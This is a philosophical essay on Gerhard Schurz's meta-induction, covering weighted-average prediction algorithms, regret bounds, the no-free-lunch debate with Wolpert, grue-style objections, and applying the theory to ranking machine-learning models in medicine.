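Gerhard Schurz calls ordinary induction about events object-induction, and induction about methods of prediction meta-induction. Someone who uses meta-induction records how well each available method has done and bases their own predictions on those of the methods. If they can see an oracle's predictions, they will come to follow the oracle.

The simplest way to rely on past success is to copy whichever method has the best record. *In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz 2023) explains that this can fail completely. Suppose a company has two spam filters, and spammers find out each day which one it is using and write messages that fool only that filter. The company starts with filter A, which fails while B succeeds, so it switches to B, which then fails while A succeeds. The filter the company uses fails every day, although each filter succeeds half the time.

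Schurz therefore recommends a weighted average, using an algorithm that computer scientists had developed for combining the advice of several experts. Suppose a hospital has ten models, each of which gives a probability that a mole is malignant. For each patient, the hospital calculates

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability from model $i$ and $w_i$ is that model's current weight. A biopsy then shows whether the mole was malignant. A model that gave a malignant mole a probability of 0.8 has an error of 0.2 and earns a score of 0.8. The hospital adds this to the model's total score $S_i$. With $m$ models and $n$ patients so far, the new weight is

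$$w_i = e^{\eta S_i}, \qquad \eta = \sqrt{\frac{8\ln m}{n+1}}.$$

After 100 patients, $\eta$ is about 0.43. If one of the ten models has scored 80 and the others 70 each, its weight is about 72 times that of each rival, which gives it 89% of the total. If it had scored only 72, it would have 21%. The hospital therefore relies mostly on one model when that model has a clear lead, and spreads the weight more evenly when the records are similar. The same method would give the two spam filters about equal weight and match their score of one half.

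The shortfall from the best model's average score is called the regret. Spelda and Stritecky state Schurz's limit on it as

$$\text{regret} \leq 1.78\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{n}}.$$

With ten models, the hospital's average score is at most about 0.27 below the best model's after 100 patients, and at most about 0.027 below after 10,000.

This holds for every possible sequence of patients, and the main step of the proof is short. Suppose that $\eta$ stays fixed, and write each weight as $e^{-\eta L_i}$, where $L_i$ is the model's total error. (This divides all the weights by the same number, so the average is unchanged.) At the start the weights add up to $m$. Whenever the hospital has an error of $\ell$ on a patient, the sum falls to at most $e^{-\eta\ell+\eta^2/8}$ times its previous size, which follows from another result of Hoeffding's. But the sum can never be smaller than the best model's weight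 alone. If $L$ is the hospital's total error and $L^*$ the best model's, then after $n$ patients

$$e^{-\eta L^*} \leq m\,e^{-\eta L + \eta^2 n/8}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L - L^* \leq \frac{\ln m}{\eta} + \frac{\eta n}{8}.$$

If $\eta$ is $\sqrt{8\ln m/n}$, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{n\ln m/2}$, and dividing by $n$ gives an average regret that shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln m/n}$. The constant 1.78 is larger than the one from this calculation because the hospital doesn't know in advance how many patients there will be and has to adjust $\eta$ as it goes. The proof doesn't depend on where the patients come from, so it needs no i.i.d. or uniformity assumption.

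### What the guarantee requires

The number of methods must be finite at any time, although Schurz has shown that it can grow if the growth is slower than exponential. The hospital must also be able to see each method's predictions and record. Schurz defends this restriction by arguing that methods nobody can access are irrelevant to what a person should do.

Errors must lie between 0 and 1, and the measure of error must be convex, which means that the error of an average of several predictions is never greater than the average of their errors. The hospital must therefore be free to give answers such as 0.4. If it had to answer yes or no by a fixed rule, and one of its methods always predicted "malignant" while another always predicted "benign", the hospital would be wrong every time on some sequence of patients. One of the two methods would be right for at least half of those patients, so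 the regret would be at least one half, however long the hospital continued.

One remedy is to choose at random, saying "malignant" 40% of the time when the average is 0.4. The guarantee then covers only the expected score, and it fails if the outcomes can depend on the random choices. Schurz prefers to divide the answers among a group. If 20 of 50 doctors say "malignant", their average score is close to the score for answering 0.4, and rounding to a whole number of doctors adds at most 0.01 to the regret.

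Finally, the hospital has to learn the outcome after each prediction, and has to record it correctly.

### Wolpert and Schurz on free lunches

Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems seem to conflict with this result, but *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (Wolpert, 2021) explains why both can be true. The theorems imply that every method has the same average success when all possible sequences have equal weight, while meta-induction never falls far behind any available method and is sometimes far ahead.

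Across 100 equally weighted worlds, the weighted average could score 0.01 less than model A in 99 and 0.99 more in the last. Their average scores would then be equal, but someone who chose the weighted average could do worse than A by at most 0.01, while someone who chose A could do worse by 0.99. Wolpert accepts that such differences exist and calls them free lunches, but he denies that they give a reason to prefer meta-induction under the usual form of Bayesian decision theory, in which only the expected score matters.

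Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that the equal weights give a probability of zero to the uncountably many infinite sequences on which meta-induction beats inferior methods in the long run. Schurz adds that intelligent prediction can succeed only on such sequences, so nobody should rule them out from the start.

Schurz finds meta-induction harder to defend in the short run, when it has some regret, meaning that it predicts less well than the best method available to it. He argues that meta-induction does well on regular sequences, as ordinary induction does, and avoids very bad results on irregular ones, as a cautious method that always predicts 0.5 does. He cites simulations he published with Paul Thorn in 2022 as evidence that one method can do both.

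Wolpert mistakenly thinks Schurz wants everyone to treat all frequencies as equally likely, and objects that statistical physics successfully treats all arrangements of particles as equally likely instead. Schurz replies that he recommends no particular weighting, and that these weightings are degrees of belief, not claims about particles. Wolpert also points out that anti-cross-validation does better than cross-validation under some weightings. Schurz agrees, but says that anyone who can see anti-cross-validation's predictions can add it to their pool of methods and will then do nearly as well.

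The remaining disagreement is about how to choose under uncertainty. A hospital that gave every sequence the same weight would have no reason to care about the guarantee. If a hospital has no defensible weights, it can reasonably prefer a method that limits its regret, but the theorem does not prove that such caution is required.

### From meta-induction to ordinary induction

The theorem doesn't favour object-induction, since it would also support following astrologers if they had the best record. Schurz therefore adds an empirical step. He says that in many fields some method of object-induction has been much more successful than every non-inductive method, and that the reverse hasn't been true in any field. So meta-induction currently favours object-induction. He considers this argument non-circular because the case for meta-induction was mathematical and did not assume that the past is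 a guide to the future.

Sterkenburg thinks the argument comes close to justifying induction, with two main qualifications. It depends on a very strong empirical claim about the success of the scientific method, which he equates with object-induction. It also justifies following science only for now. If astrologers began to predict better than scientists next year, the same argument would eventually justify following the astrologers. The argument therefore gives a person a reason to use an inductive prediction today, but no reason to expect that induction will deserve the same trust in ten years.

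Bakshi doubts that even this much follows. To check the record of object-induction, we have to know which methods count as object-inductive. Schurz and Thorn suggested in 2020 that Norton's material theory could identify them in each domain. Bakshi replies that Norton's theory can conflict with theirs. For example, Marie Curie's inference about radium chloride was good on Norton's view because of a fact about crystals, although nobody had a record of successful predictions about it.

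Chemists had a good record of inferring the crystal forms of other salts, but using that record to defend Curie's inference requires judging that she used the same method. Chemistry justifies that judgment better than the record does.

The identification problem matters less to a hospital with ten models, because it can keep a record for each without deciding which are inductive. Bakshi's other problem still affects the hospital, because for every method with a good record, there are others that agree with it up to now and differ from it later. A "grue" method has the same record as ordinary induction until the date in its definition, so meta-induction gives both equal weight.

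Suppose the pool contains only these two methods, and people have examined 10,000 emeralds by the end of 2099. For the next emerald, one method predicts green and the other blue, and the weighted average is 0.5. If all later emeralds are green, the method that predicts green needs more than 90 of them to reach 90% of the weight. The guarantee still holds, because the regret is small when averaged over 10,000 emeralds, but the record gave no reason to expect green.

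One of Schurz's replies to problems of this kind is that nobody uses grue-like methods, so they have no actual record. Shogenji had suggested including all the methods that switch once, since only one of them disagrees with ordinary induction about the next case. Schurz rejects this because half of the methods disagree once they can switch any number of times. He also shows that someone can do nearly as well as the best sequence of switches by keeping records only for the basic methods, provided that the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of predictions. Again, this limits the regret but does not determine what to predict next.

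Schurz also suggests leaving out grue-like methods because they are more complex. Bakshi objects that this assumes complex methods will not turn out to be right, which is an inductive assumption. The objection seems correct. Someone has to choose the pool of methods, and if the only one that ever predicts anything other than "green" first does so tomorrow, that choice matters as much as the record.

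This problem arises in practice with the 50 copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues trained. A hospital that weighted such copies by their record on ordinary pictures would weight them almost equally. It would learn which to prefer only after it had results from the new conditions.

### From "reliable" to "optimal so far"

Spelda and Stritecky use meta-induction to argue that the contract between people and a model is optimal, given the records now available, rather than reliable. The methods being compared are ways of producing a model, each with its own training data, settings and form of risk minimisation. The outcomes are whether people used the models in conditions that resembled the training conditions, as the models required.

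Spelda and Stritecky recommend using public leaderboards as the success records. Many websites already rank models by their accuracy on a shared test. Spelda and Stritecky want more of these leaderboards, and want them to include results from actual use, because meta-induction becomes more useful as more records are made public.

Public records would help, but an ordinary leaderboard doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Its readers usually pick the model at the top, the strategy that failed with the spam filters. Many leaderboards also rank models on one fixed test, so they record success on that test rather than in use.

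The numbers are also discouraging. Suppose a leaderboard lists 1,000 models with results from 20 hospitals, and each hospital counts as one round. The limit on regret is then

$$1.78\sqrt{\frac{\ln 1000}{20}} \approx 1.05,$$

which is no limit at all, since the regret can never exceed 1. To bring it down to 0.05 would take almost 8,800 hospitals. Wolpert makes a similar criticism of meta-induction as an account of science, where people compare only a few theories and change them rarely. With three theories and 20 occasions for choosing between them, the limit is about 0.42.

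Counting patients instead of hospitals gives much larger numbers but creates a problem when conditions change. Suppose that after 10,000 close-ups, model A is 500 points ahead of every other model. The next 100 pictures are phone snapshots, and A gets all of them completely wrong while B gets them all right. A is still 400 points ahead, so the hospital keeps following A and gets nearly all the snapshots wrong. Its regret is close to zero because A is still the best single model over all 10,100 pictures.

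Spelda and Stritecky say that meta-induction can adapt to any distribution shift, but this claim is about the long run. Some versions compete with the best sequence of switches between methods, and these would move to B sooner. Their regret bounds are looser, though, and the hospital would still need results for some snapshots before it knew to switch.

### Late, missing and false results

Spelda and Stritecky admit that late results can increase regret in the short run. Suppose, for example, that patient 1's biopsy result arrives just before patient 101, patient 2's just before patient 102, and so on. The hospital can run 100 separate copies of the algorithm in rotation, so that the first handles patients 1, 101, 201 and so on. Each copy then gets each patient's result before it sees its next patient, but after 10,000 patients it has seen only 100. The limit on regret is therefore 0.27 instead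 of 0.027, though it still falls toward zero in the long run.

Missing results can do more damage. If the hospital takes biopsies only of moles that its weighted average marks as suspicious, it may never find out about a kind of cancer that all its leading models miss. A model that recognises this cancer would get no credit for it, and might even lose weight because of its other mistakes. Computer scientists study a related problem, called the "multi-armed bandit", in which a gambler sees only the payout of the slot machine he plays. Schurz notes that a modified form of meta-induction still works for this problem, with a slightly worse limit on regret. Part of each method's weight then has to be independent of its record, so that the gambler sometimes tries machines that seem bad. For the hospital, this would mean checking some moles that look harmless, which would burden those patients.

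Results can also go missing because people don't report failures. Suppose model A worked in 24 of 30 hospitals and all of them reported, so its record is 80%. Model B worked in only 15 of 30, but the leaderboard includes all 15 successes and just three of the failures. B's record is then 15 out of 18, or 83%, so it ranks above A despite working in fewer hospitals.

The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses every outcome after seeing how the models work, as long as the hospital records the outcomes correctly. If a share $c$ of the recorded outcomes is false, the hospital's recorded score and the best model's can each be wrong by up to $c$, so the true regret can exceed the limit by up to $2c$. With 5% false results, the limit rises from 0.027 to 0.127, and adding more patients does not remove the extra 0.10.

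There may be no results for black holes and ancient climates. Every total score is then zero and every weight is 1, so the algorithm gives a plain average of the available models. Spelda and Stritecky say that people must substitute local or simulated data for the missing results. They still call the contract optimal, but without results, "optimal" no longer refers to any record of success with black holes.

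### Is being the best available enough?

Schurz says that an optimal method may be only "the best of a bad lot". If ten skin classifiers do no better than coin flips, their weighted average will do about as badly, and the theorem will still hold. He therefore advises using meta-induction on top of a collection of good methods and continuing to improve the collection.

If someone has to make a prediction and has no other way to make it, they have a reason to use the best available model. A hospital usually has alternatives, including its own dermatologists. It can add their judgments to the pool as an eleventh method. If the dermatologists are right much more often than the models, they will soon get more weight. But if the hospital compares models only with each other, ranking first gives it no reason to replace a doctor with the best model.

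The average score can also hide how serious the errors are. The hospital could weight errors by their severity, but the theorem requires the worst possible loss to count as 1. If missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a false alarm counts as 0.01. A regret of 0.027 per patient is then equivalent to 2.7 false alarms for every patient. A hospital may need a much longer record, or a standard that a model has to meet before it enters the pool.

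Knowledge of the domain can help to set that standard. Schurz and Thorn recommend that someone with good reason to think a method suits the conditions should add it to the pool and keep using meta-induction. The blue-dye factory could include both the laboratory's original model and the formula its engineer corrected for the wider tube. If the engineer is right, the corrected formula will soon have most of the weight, but if she has overlooked something, the weight can shift elsewhere after later measurements.
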